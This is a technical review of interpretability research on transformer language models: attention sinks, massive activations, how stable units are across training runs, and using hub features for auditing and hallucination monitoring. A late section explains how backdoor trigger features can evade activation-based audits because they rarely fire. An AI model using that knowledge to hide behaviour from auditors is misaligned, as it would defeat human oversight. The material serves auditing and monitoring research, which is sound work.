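The design of the MLP block mattered less than the structure of trained models might suggest. With an older, ungated type of MLP, the largest activation was still 3,369. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced every MLP block with an attention block, the largest activation was 637 and the sink ratio was 73.9%. No single block in that model strongly amplified activations, so the large values built up gradually over many layers.

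Head size had a clearer effect. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, the sink ratio was 11.0% and the largest activation was 1,205, compared with 46.0% and 3,818 for the standard 32 heads of 128 dimensions. A larger head has more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the other keys. These results support a pattern in the Pythia models, where Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that fewer heads for a given width predicted higher final ratios.

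### Replacing the sink with a gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, give each head a more direct way than a sink to reduce its contribution. They multiply its output Y by a gate,

Y′ = Y × sigmoid(XW)

where X is the current token's normalised vector and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function always gives a number between 0 and 1, so the head can reduce its output almost to zero wherever its attention goes. With the gate, the average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

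The gate also lowered perplexity, from 6.026 to 5.761 in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens. It added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A simpler version with one gate value per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gain was smaller, from 6.180 to 6.130. The gates increased running time by less than 2%.

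Gated models could also be trained at higher learning rates. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without gates failed to train on a trillion tokens. With gates, it reached a perplexity of 7.078 at that rate, better than the 7.363 the ungated model reached at a lower rate.

Experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues help explain why gates remove sinks. The sink ratio was 42.2% with a gate whose learned values were fixed, 41.1% with a gate that depended only on the token's position, and 31.2% with a gate that depended on the current representation but was shared by all heads. Sinks almost disappeared only when each head or channel had its own input-dependent gate. These results support their description of sinks as a form of gating.

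Another solution is to change the attention formula. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, add 1 to the denominator:

weight(i) = exp(x(i)) / [1 + Σ exp(x(j))]

where x(i) is the score of token i. The 1 acts like an invisible token with a score of zero and nothing to retrieve, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. In a small GPT-2 model, this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without making the model worse at predicting text.

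### Dependence on a part that other models do not need

The models retrained with Sandwich normalisation or DynamicTanh have many sinks but much smaller spikes. This seems to conflict with the ablation of LLaMA3 8B, in which deleting the massive activations also eliminated every sink.

Removing spikes from a trained model tests something different from training a model without them. In LLaMA3 8B, training had adjusted the heads' queries to match the key that the spike produces. When the spike is removed, no token has that key, and the heads can't learn a new target during the test. In the DynamicTanh model, spikes were never available for this purpose, so training produced heads that rely on something else.

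Setting at most four activations to zero makes LLaMA2-7B useless, so anyone who edits or compresses it has to preserve its massive activations. But a language model doesn't necessarily need them. A gated model similar in size and design to LLaMA2-7B, whose largest activation is about 200, predicts text as well as its ungated counterpart.

The successful designs all let each head contribute little when it finds nothing relevant. A sink, a gate and the extra 1 in the denominator can all do this. Models may generally need some mechanism like this, but it doesn't have to involve a massive activation. These experiments used models of up to 15 billion parameters, so they don't establish how well each alternative works at the largest scales.

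### Gradient sinks

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes an explanation based on backpropagation for why ordinary training produces massive activations if models can do without them. Backpropagation is the part of training that works backwards through the model to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation would alter the error.

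Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to a head's output, and they also determine how much of the gradient returns to that token. For the value vector v(s) of token s, the gradient is

gradient of v(s) = Σ a(t,s) × g(t)

where a(t,s) is the attention that token t gives to token s, g(t) is the gradient of the head's output at token t, and the sum runs over s and all later tokens. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token 75% of their attention. If their gradients are all the same, the first token receives 750 times the gradient of one token. If the gradients are equally large but unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is about 24 times as large as one of them. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink.

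In models including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens (median across layers). Most of the excess came through the value vectors, as expected from the formula.

A massive activation can reduce this gradient before it reaches earlier layers, because normalisation shrinks the gradient passing back through it by roughly the same factor as it shrinks the vector. Doubling a massive activation hardly changes what the next block receives, but it halves the gradient that passes back. This would explain why training keeps making massive activations larger.

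To test this account, Chen and colleagues added another way to reduce the gradient, which they call V-scale. It replaces each value vector v with

v × r / (r + C)

where r is the squared length of v and C is a learned constant for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If r is a ninth of C, the vector shrinks to 10% of its length, and its gradient shrinks to 10% in most directions and 28% along the vector itself. If r is much larger than C, almost nothing changes. V-scale doesn't alter the queries or keys, so it has no direct effect on where the head attends.

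In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median gradient-sink ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained strong, but the first token's activations became much smaller. A 1-billion-parameter model with V-scale also kept its sinks and had smaller activations, and its perplexity on Wikipedia was 22.83, compared with 22.84 for the standard version.

V-scale also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, which might itself suppress massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a 0.3-billion-parameter control model that applied V-scale's adjustment only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial attention sinks remained. This is strong evidence that concentrated gradients are a cause of massive activations in small Llama-like models, though perhaps not the only one.

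The account also explains why gates can remove both sinks and spikes. Without a sink, the first token has no concentrated gradient for a spike to reduce.

One result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues seems to point the other way. They trained a model to predict only the tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096. Its sink ratio fell to 13.0%, but its largest activation rose to 38,470, ten times the standard figure. They conclude that sinks mainly support short-range prediction. However, they measured sinks in texts of 64 tokens, and the model was never trained to predict tokens at such early positions. Tokens beyond position 1,024 may still have attended heavily to the first token and sent large gradients back to it. Measuring the sink ratio at those positions would settle the question.

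### The choice of optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For years, nearly all large language models used Adam or its close relative AdamW. Adam changes each parameter by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v gives every parameter its own step size. If two parameters have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, plain gradient descent changes the first 100 times as much as the second, while Adam changes both by about the same amount.

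Rotating the axes of the residual stream would change the path Adam takes during training, but not the path plain gradient descent takes. Adam can therefore favour particular residual dimensions, which plain gradient descent is much less likely to do.

Kaul and colleagues tested this with OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule and rotates the result back. They combined it with their change to the attention formula in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The activations below are the largest in each layer, averaged over the layers:

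| Attention formula and optimiser | Perplexity | Largest at first token | Largest at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 22.9 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Extra 1, Adam | 22.7 | 1,134 | 968 |
| Standard, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 4,285 | 433 |
| Extra 1, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 318 | 262 |

The change to attention mostly affected the first token, while the change of optimiser had its greatest proportional effect on the other tokens. This fits the distinction between massive activations, which occur at a few tokens, and outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens. But the causes interact. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect on either column, and only combining it with the attention change removed the large values.

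In shorter runs that all included the extra 1, the largest activation was 432 with Adam, 44 with OrthoAdam and 13 with plain gradient descent. Even with eight times as much training, plain gradient descent had a worse perplexity (33.4) than Adam (26.6) or OrthoAdam (26.8). These runs used a single learned scale in each normalisation step. When Kaul and colleagues gave every coordinate its own scale, as most models do, the largest activation with OrthoAdam rose to 737.

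He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, reached a similar conclusion with SOAP, an optimiser that applies AdamW after a rotation it learns during training. They measured concentration by

kurtosis = (1/d) Σ s(j)²

where d is the number of dimensions and s(j) is the average squared activation of dimension j, scaled so that the mean over all dimensions is 1. The result is 1 if every dimension is equally active and d if a single dimension has all the activity. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and also improved perplexity, from 15.40 to 14.80.

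He and colleagues also reduced outliers by changing the architecture while keeping AdamW. Their Outlier Protected block removes the standard normalisation layers and stabilises attention in other ways. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design, and training loss was about the same. Dettmers and colleagues had found outliers in every layer of models of about this size, so size alone does not make outliers inevitable. The 7-billion-parameter runs used only 6 billion tokens, but the new block also kept kurtosis at least ten times lower in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens.

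Some large models are now trained with Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update to a weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam gives each entry its own step size (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used Muon, and Kimi K2 used a variant of it.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that outliers persisted in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon alone. Outliers were absent even after a trillion tokens of training with OSP, a recipe that combines Muon with changes to the architecture. Findings about massive activations in older models may therefore not carry over to newer ones, and researchers should test them again in each new model family.

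### Robustness to small changes

Massive activations may also have a useful effect. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that they make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The argument begins with the ReLU, a simple nonlinear function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron that uses it switches on or off at a boundary, and an input vector x lies at a distance of

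|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

from that boundary, where w contains the neuron's weights and b is its bias. With weights of (1, 1) and no bias, the input (1, 1) is 1.4 from the boundary, while (100, 1) is 71 from it. A small change to the second input could hardly switch the neuron. If every neuron gives enough weight to the massive coordinate, the same holds for the whole layer.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested several networks by adding small changes designed to alter their predictions. A small GPT trained on Shakespeare kept 59.4% of its predictions under this attack. When they set its four largest activations to zero, it kept 2.0%, compared with 57.3% when they zeroed four random activations. During the training of Pythia 1.4B, robustness and the massive activations rose at about the same time.

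These results don't show that massive activations develop because they make a model robust. Zeroing the four activations also reduced the GPT's ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so its loss of robustness may be part of a more general failure. The theory leaves out attention and normalisation, although normalisation determines how much of a massive activation the next block receives. Every token had large activations in the GPT and Pythia models, but only one or two tokens do in LLaMA2-7B, so the argument would not apply to most of its tokens.

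Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in image classifiers without attention, where neither attention sinks nor gradient sinks can be the cause. A better test of the robustness account would be to attack a gated model and an ungated one trained on the same data. If massive activations provide the robustness, the gated model should be easier to disrupt even though it predicts ordinary text equally well.

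## Whether the same hubs appear in different training runs

Retraining a model with a different design can shrink or eliminate its massive activations. Retraining it with the same design may or may not produce the same hubs. If it doesn't, researchers can't carry over what they learned about the first model's hubs and have to start again with every model.

Whether the same hubs appear in different training runs depends on whether "the same" refers to a hub's identity or its role. Its identity is the particular unit, such as dimension 1415 of LLaMA2-7B. Its role is what that unit does for the rest of the network, such as giving the sink token a huge, nearly constant value. Either can change with a new input, longer training, fine-tuning, or retraining from a new random seed (the number that determines the model's initial weights).

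Within a trained model, hubs depend little on the input. Zheng and colleagues found much the same correlation hubs across different texts. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that the same three dimensions had the largest values at the sink in ten unrelated passages.

### Checkpoints of one run

Training changes weights gradually and never renumbers the units, so researchers can follow a unit by its number across checkpoints. Massive activations settle into particular dimensions early. In Pythia-410M, the three dimensions that were largest at the sink token when training ended had been the three largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the token's squared length grew much more slowly, reaching 55% at step 16,000 and 99% at the end. Outlier dimensions can be just as stable. In a BERT-base model retrained from a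 new seed, Puccetti and colleagues found the same two outlier dimensions at every checkpoint.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE at about ten checkpoints each. Attention heads that became sinks, meaning that they attended overwhelmingly to the first token, remained sinks in all three models. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

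The set of heads that performs a more specialised function can change during training. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head looks up B when A appears again. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. Of all the heads in either set, only 29% to 33% were in both. In OLMo, the sets differed only because new heads joined. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also stopped working as induction heads. Zeroing three of these heads in Pythia when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. Zeroing them in the finished model had almost no effect, and by then all three had become attention sinks.

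A head can also drop off the list and still affect the model's output. One of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads later switched to attending to previous occurrences of the current token. Copying depends on this step, and zeroing the head at the end of training still reduced performance by 3.1 points.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. Throughout training, a few heads carried most of the information about grammatical number, but no model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000. The important heads may change less in very small models. In a 14-million-parameter model, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads kept their function throughout training.

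Li and Subramani measured how much of each example's circuit in OLMo-2-1B recurs across other examples of the same task. This reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. The result doesn't show whether particular units stayed in use, since each checkpoint could reuse a different set. The early peak is also hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so the early circuits may not have been solving the tasks.

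### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so each unit keeps its number. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned their models with four random seeds per task. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each had dimensions that were outliers for every task and seed. The pattern was weaker in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, where no dimension was an outlier in more than 70% of the runs.

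These seeds affected only the fine-tuning. All the runs of a model started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show that outliers would reappear in the same dimensions if the model were pretrained again. The four most common outlier dimensions in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, match BERT's, but this match doesn't show that either, because DistilBERT's training began with weights copied from BERT.

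Neurons that matter for a particular task change much more. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) listed the 200 MLP neurons that best distinguished two kinds of prompt in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models. The two versions of each model shared only 8% to 29% of these neurons. This is still far more than chance, since two random lists of 200 from the smaller model's 131,072 neurons would usually share none. Some of the difference may come from small changes in ranking near the cut-off.

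The lists exclude neurons that are highly active whatever the prompt, so we can learn little about hubs from this result. Three always-on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B provide better evidence. Shilov and colleagues found them in the base version, and Arora and colleagues found the same three in the instruction-tuned version. These neurons stayed prominent through instruction tuning, while most of the task neurons in the smaller models did not stay on their lists.

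### Why unit numbers change between seeds

Units with the same number in different training runs need not have the same role. An MLP block adds up the contributions of its neurons, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping neurons 5 and 900, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the block computes. The same is true of the heads in a layer, and of residual dimensions if one renumbers them throughout the model. Because the initial weights are random, nothing ties a particular role to a particular number.

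Retrained models do have hubs with different numbers:

| Model | Run | Outlier dimensions, or largest dimensions at the sink (in numerical order) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Published model | 308, 381 |
| BERT-base | Retrained | 218, 674 |
| Pythia-410M | Default seed | 130, 357, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | Seed 1 | 27, 110, 345 |
| Pythia-410M | Seed 2 | 216, 424, 584 |
| 51-million-parameter model | Seed 1337 | 207, 308, 399 |
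| 51-million-parameter model | Seed 2024 | 114, 263, 399 |

Pythia-410M has 1,024 residual dimensions, so three random sets of three would have no members in common about 97% of the time. The lack of overlap is therefore expected if every dimension is equally likely to hold the sink token's extreme values. A few dimensions came to hold those values in each run, so the lack of overlap doesn't mean that the three runs produced different solutions.

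Some details of the role vary between training runs. McClendon and colleagues found that seeds differed in the number of sink dimensions (from one to three), the layer where those dimensions first appeared, and the position of the sink token. When Kovaleva and colleagues retrained BERT-medium, their model had one outlier dimension, while the published version had two.

Several dimensions can also share the role. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410M's training, removing any one of the three main sink dimensions reduced attention to the sink by at most 1.5 percentage points, while removing all three reduced it by 8 points. McClendon and colleagues suggest that suppressing individual dimensions may therefore fail, because the sink will re-form on others. The different seeds, which they cite as confirmation, show that a new model can use other dimensions, but not that a trained model would switch to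 them. When they suppressed a massive activation and resumed training, it grew back in the same dimension, and they did not test what happens if it could not grow back there.

Massive activations also occur across model families, though their dimensions can differ, as Sun, Chen and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Shi and colleagues found that models of several sizes and families have a layer that creates them. Attention sinks also have a typical depth. In all three models that Xu studied, no head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint.

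### Universal neurons

Massive activations are easy to recognise in any model because their values are extreme, but researchers have to match ordinary neurons by behaviour. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five GPT-2 models with the same design and data but different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens, then correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens have a correlation close to 1, even if their index numbers differ.

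With tens of thousands of candidates, even a neuron with no real counterpart will have a best match. Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures contain much the same information but no longer keep it in individual neurons. The score for neuron i is

excess(i) = average over the other models of [max ρ(i,j) − max ρ′(i,j)]

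where ρ(i,j) is the correlation with neuron j, and ρ′(i,j) is the correlation with mixture j. If a neuron's best matches in the four models average 0.85 and the best mixtures average 0.30, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5.

By this standard, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The great majority of neurons had no close counterpart even when only the seed changed. Universal neurons usually had good matches in all four other models, and the best and worst of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average.

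Most universal neurons have clear interpretations. Some respond to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, to medical text, or to the token's position. Gurnee and colleagues also examined weights for recurring roles and found neurons that promote or suppress a set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and neurons that adjust the model's certainty about its next token. Others control how strongly an attention head attends to the first token, which can effectively switch the head off. These last neurons help operate the attention sink, so their role may recur for the same reason the sink does.

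*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-2 small at three checkpoints, using 5 million tokens and a slightly different averaging procedure. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000, and more than 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. But raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share at step 300,000 from 11.33% to 2.41%.

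Nandan and colleagues also zeroed the universal neurons, which changed the models' predictions substantially. They report that zeroing all the others, about 95% of the total, had little effect. If so, about 5% of the neurons account for most of the MLP blocks' effect on the predictions. This would be hard to reconcile with the experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, in which the model failed when it kept only 1% to 3% of its MLP outputs but worked almost normally with 10% to 18%. However, their methods description refers to "control (non-universal) neurons", so the comparison group may have been much smaller than 95% of the neurons. The universal neurons might also have large constant activations, and zeroing them would then exaggerate how much information they carry. Mean ablation of equal-sized groups from the same layers would help to settle both questions.

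Neither study counted connections, so universal neurons may not be hubs. A neuron that responds to commas, for example, could appear in every model and have very little influence.

### Attention heads

Attention heads are easier to compare than neurons because their attention patterns refer directly to tokens. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 model designs with up to 124 million parameters, using 50 seeds for most and 5 for the largest. They compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on 100 prompts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged these similarity scores.

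In a model with eight layers, the average stability of heads was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep models. Using AdamW instead of Adam made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no change in perplexity, so variation between runs depends partly on the training method.

The score has no random baseline, and attention sinks could inflate it. Suppose two heads each put 90% of their attention on the first token and 10% on different tokens. Their patterns have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even though they retrieve different information. Heads can therefore score as highly stable because they share a sink, not because they perform the same specialised function.

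Bali and colleagues also removed individual heads and compared the rise in perplexity with each head's stability. In deeper layers, removing the less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. The most important heads may therefore not be the easiest to find again in another run.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the measure ignores rotations. Two models can score high if the relationships among their tokens are similar, even if the models store the same information in different dimensions. The result fits the idea that independent runs learn similar representations without giving individual units the same roles.

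Different model families can also use different components for the same task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that models of about a billion parameters from different families use different circuits for induction. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied how models work out which of two people receives an object. Every model's circuit had three types of attention head, but Pythia-160M's circuit lacked a fourth type, which detects repeated tokens.

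### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because two autoencoders trained on the activations of a single trained model can learn different features if their random seeds differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and found that only 42% had a good match. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the figure was 30% in another comparison, on Llama-3-8B.

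Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can do much better by choosing a suitable autoencoder. They pair every feature in one dictionary with exactly one feature in another and calculate

consistency = (1/n) × Σ |cos(a(i), b(i))|

where a(i) and b(i) are the directions of the two features in pair i, n is the number of pairs, and the pairing is the one that gives the highest total. On language model activations, an autoencoder that allows only a fixed number of active features (TopK) reached 0.80.

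An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features recurred. The same average could come from 70% of the pairs having a similarity of 0.97 and the other 30% having a similarity of 0.40. The advantage of TopK is also disputed. In an artificial test with 16 known features, Song and colleagues found that TopK scored 0.97 at recovering them, against 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier research in which TopK autoencoders shared fewer features between runs than standard ones of similar sparsity.

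Dictionary size also affects how consistent features are between runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an autoencoder with only 15 features five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. With so few features, each must represent a broad pattern in the activations, which leaves less room for the solutions to differ.

Song and colleagues found that features that fire more often are more reproducible. A possible explanation comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which argues that an autoencoder with limited capacity first recovers the most prevalent features in its data, and that a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries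 trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

If frequent features tend to have more connections, hubs should be among the easiest features to find again. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that different autoencoders use different features to reconstruct the dominant direction that massive activations create. These features can rank highest by importance, so the most prominent features in a dictionary may be among the least reproducible, even though they represent the same direction each time.

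All these experiments vary the autoencoder's seed, size or training text, but not the language model's seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that language models trained with different seeds agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. This suggests that the features behind common predictions may recur as well, but the evidence comes from the models' outputs, and two models can make the same prediction in different ways.

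### Features with many connections

No published study appears to have matched high-degree features across independently trained models. Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer covers a single trained model. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the best-connected early features represent broad cellular processes, such as RNA processing and cholesterol production. The leading hub affected 8,028 features across 17 later layers. A second run might well give the same broad processes many connections. However, early features have more later features to influence, so their position explains some of their connections.

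Researchers could test this directly by training several models from different seeds, matching their features by correlation on the same text, and comparing how many connections the matched features have. If hubs have stable roles, a feature with many connections in one model should have a counterpart with many connections in another. Researchers would need to compare features with similar firing rates, because a feature can look well connected just because it fires often. They would also need several autoencoders for each model, to separate differences between the models from differences between the autoencoders. Correlation hubs among residual dimensions would be easier to compare because they require no autoencoder, and the published Pythia seeds already provide suitable models.

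## Hubs as targets for auditing, monitoring and intervention

Many of a model's hubs stay the same from text to text, so auditors, monitors and developers could use a single list of them for every input. Auditors could examine these hubs first, monitors could track them while the model runs, and developers could alter them to change the model's behaviour. However, a hub that stays the same on every input may reveal little about any particular input.

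### Where an auditor should look first

Connectivity is a useful guide for auditors because it doesn't depend on what researchers already understand. An auditor who read only features with recognisable meanings would miss hubs like the unlabelled ones in Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer. Missing them matters most if the model does something nobody thought to look for.

Finding the hubs also takes computing time. The Geneformer map took 17.7 hours to compute for 4,065 features in one layer of a small model. At the same rate, 100,000 features would take about 18 days. Graphs based on weights or correlations take much less computing, but interference and frequent activation can create false hubs in them.

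An auditor may also learn little from a hub about the behaviour they care about. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and found that removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. An auditor could learn from such components what the model needs to run, but not why it gave a particular answer.

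Rare behaviours are even harder to detect. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of letters. If the trigger never occurs in the auditor's texts, the features that detect it may never become active. A graph based on activations would then give them no connections, and neither would one based on ablation, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Kendiukhov left 543 features out of his map because they were active too rarely.

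Suppose an auditor has time to read 1,000 of a model's 100,000 features, and ten rare features produce a harmful behaviour. A random choice would cover about 1% of all connections. The 1,000 best-connected features would cover about 4% if the connections were distributed as in Geneformer, or 22% under an ideal power law with an exponent of 2.5. The chance of including any of the ten harmful features depends on something else, namely how well connected those ten are:

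| The ten harmful features | Chance that the 1,000 hubs include at least one |
|---|---|
| All weakly connected | 0% |
| No more or less connected than other features | 9.6% |
| Each ten times as likely as an average feature to be a hub | 65% |

A random choice would also have a 9.6% chance of including at least one of the ten. Reading the hubs is therefore a good strategy only if harmful features tend to be well connected, and the auditor would still have to recognise a harmful feature when reading it. If the ten are no better connected than average, the auditor would have to read about 99,000 features for a 90% chance of reading all ten.

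An example of the harmful behaviour would help the auditor much more. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. With a similar number here, the auditor could read every feature active at four important tokens within the limit of 1,000. If the dictionary represented the behaviour well, these would include the relevant features at those tokens, whether or not they were hubs. Hubs are more useful when the auditor has no such example and wants a general picture of the model.

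### Detecting false statements from correlation graphs

Most published monitors that use hubs or related structures try to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Zheng and colleagues paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with its true and false answers, producing 5,918 texts. They measured the correlations among a model's residual dimensions as it processed each text, then trained a small neural network to tell true answers from false ones.

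In all three models tested (GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B), the graph detector was more accurate than a similar detector that used the last token's activations, by up to 9.73%. It also outperformed three published methods based on activations.

The detector distinguished true statements from false ones in answers that the models read but did not write. This may be easier or harder than catching a model's own mistakes. The texts were also short, so one extreme value at the first token could affect many of the correlations.

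Activation probes are a weak baseline in models this small. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. It measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 400 million parameters, the range that includes GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the probes reached only 0.48 to 0.67.

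In all six models above 410 million parameters, the model's output confidence was a better detector than the activation probe, with a difference of 0.157 in Pythia-6.9B. To be useful in larger models, a graph detector would have to beat this simpler signal.

The result doesn't show that the hubs carry the signal either, because the detector received the whole graph, which for Qwen2.5-0.5B is an 896-by-896 table of correlations. The identity of the hubs can't provide much information, since most hubs are the same for every text. The strength of their connections could still vary between texts, as could the strength of all other connections.

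Zheng and colleagues also compared the graphs directly. For each question they calculated

C = C(true, true) + C(false, false) − 2 × C(true, false)

where each term is the average correlation between the graphs of two answers of the given kinds. The index is positive when answers of the same kind have more similar graphs than answers of different kinds, as they did for more than 80% of questions. This too is a property of whole graphs. Some of the similarity could come from wording, because the true answers to a question often resemble one another.

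In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of graph in three models that process images and text. Their detector classified answers as hallucinated or not with 79% to 91% accuracy, compared with 65% to 66% for a detector based on the average of the text's word vectors. They present these results as evidence that the graphs contain relevant information and don't claim that the detector is competitive. They compared it only with methods that ignore the image and the model's activations.

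The accuracy of He and colleagues' probes hardly changed when they varied the share of correlations they kept from 1% to 20%. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to lie in the strongest correlations, but these need not belong to hubs. One could test whether they do by deleting the hubs' rows and columns from the correlation table and retraining the detector. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top 1% of dimensions account for only about 2% of the entries, so a sharp drop in accuracy without them would mean that the useful signal lies mainly in the hubs.

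### Monitoring attention sinks

Attention sinks are more promising for monitoring. The massive activation at a sink is nearly constant, but how strongly heads attend to the sink can change with the text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses this signal in a monitor called SinkProbe.

For each attention head, SinkProbe calculates the average attention each token receives from later tokens. It keeps the largest scores, without recording which tokens they belong to, and uses a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the answer is a hallucination. Keeping ten scores per head gives 6,720 scores for Llama 3.2 3B.

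Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on answers from four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to questions from seven datasets. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.757 to 0.896. In most of those 23, it beat the best alternative by about 1%. Its largest lead was 4.9%, for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics problems. But on the same problems with Llama 3.2 3B, it did 6.4% worse than the best alternative.

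All six alternatives in this comparison also used attention, so it doesn't show whether SinkProbe is better than the model's confidence in its output. Some of them measure nearly the same thing. One uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention weights. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so all the entries on one side of the matrix's diagonal are zero, and the eigenvalues are simply the diagonal entries:

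eigenvalue(i) = s(i) − a(i,i)

Here s(i) is the sink score of token i, and a(i,i) is the attention the token gives to itself. So the older method already used sink scores in a slightly different form.

The information is concentrated in a few sinks per head. Accuracy improved markedly when Binkowski and colleagues increased the number of scores per head from two to five, and was at or near its best with fewer than ten. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, usually the marker at the beginning. The weaker sinks, which a monitor that recorded only the first token would miss, were more often in the answer, particularly on mathematics problems.

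The sinks that most influenced SinkProbe also tended to have long value vectors, whereas an ordinary sink has a short one and so contributes little to a head's output. SinkProbe may therefore be partly detecting heads that retrieve too much from a few tokens, rather than heads that are inactive. These results are correlations, and Binkowski and colleagues did not test whether changing the sinks would prevent hallucinations.

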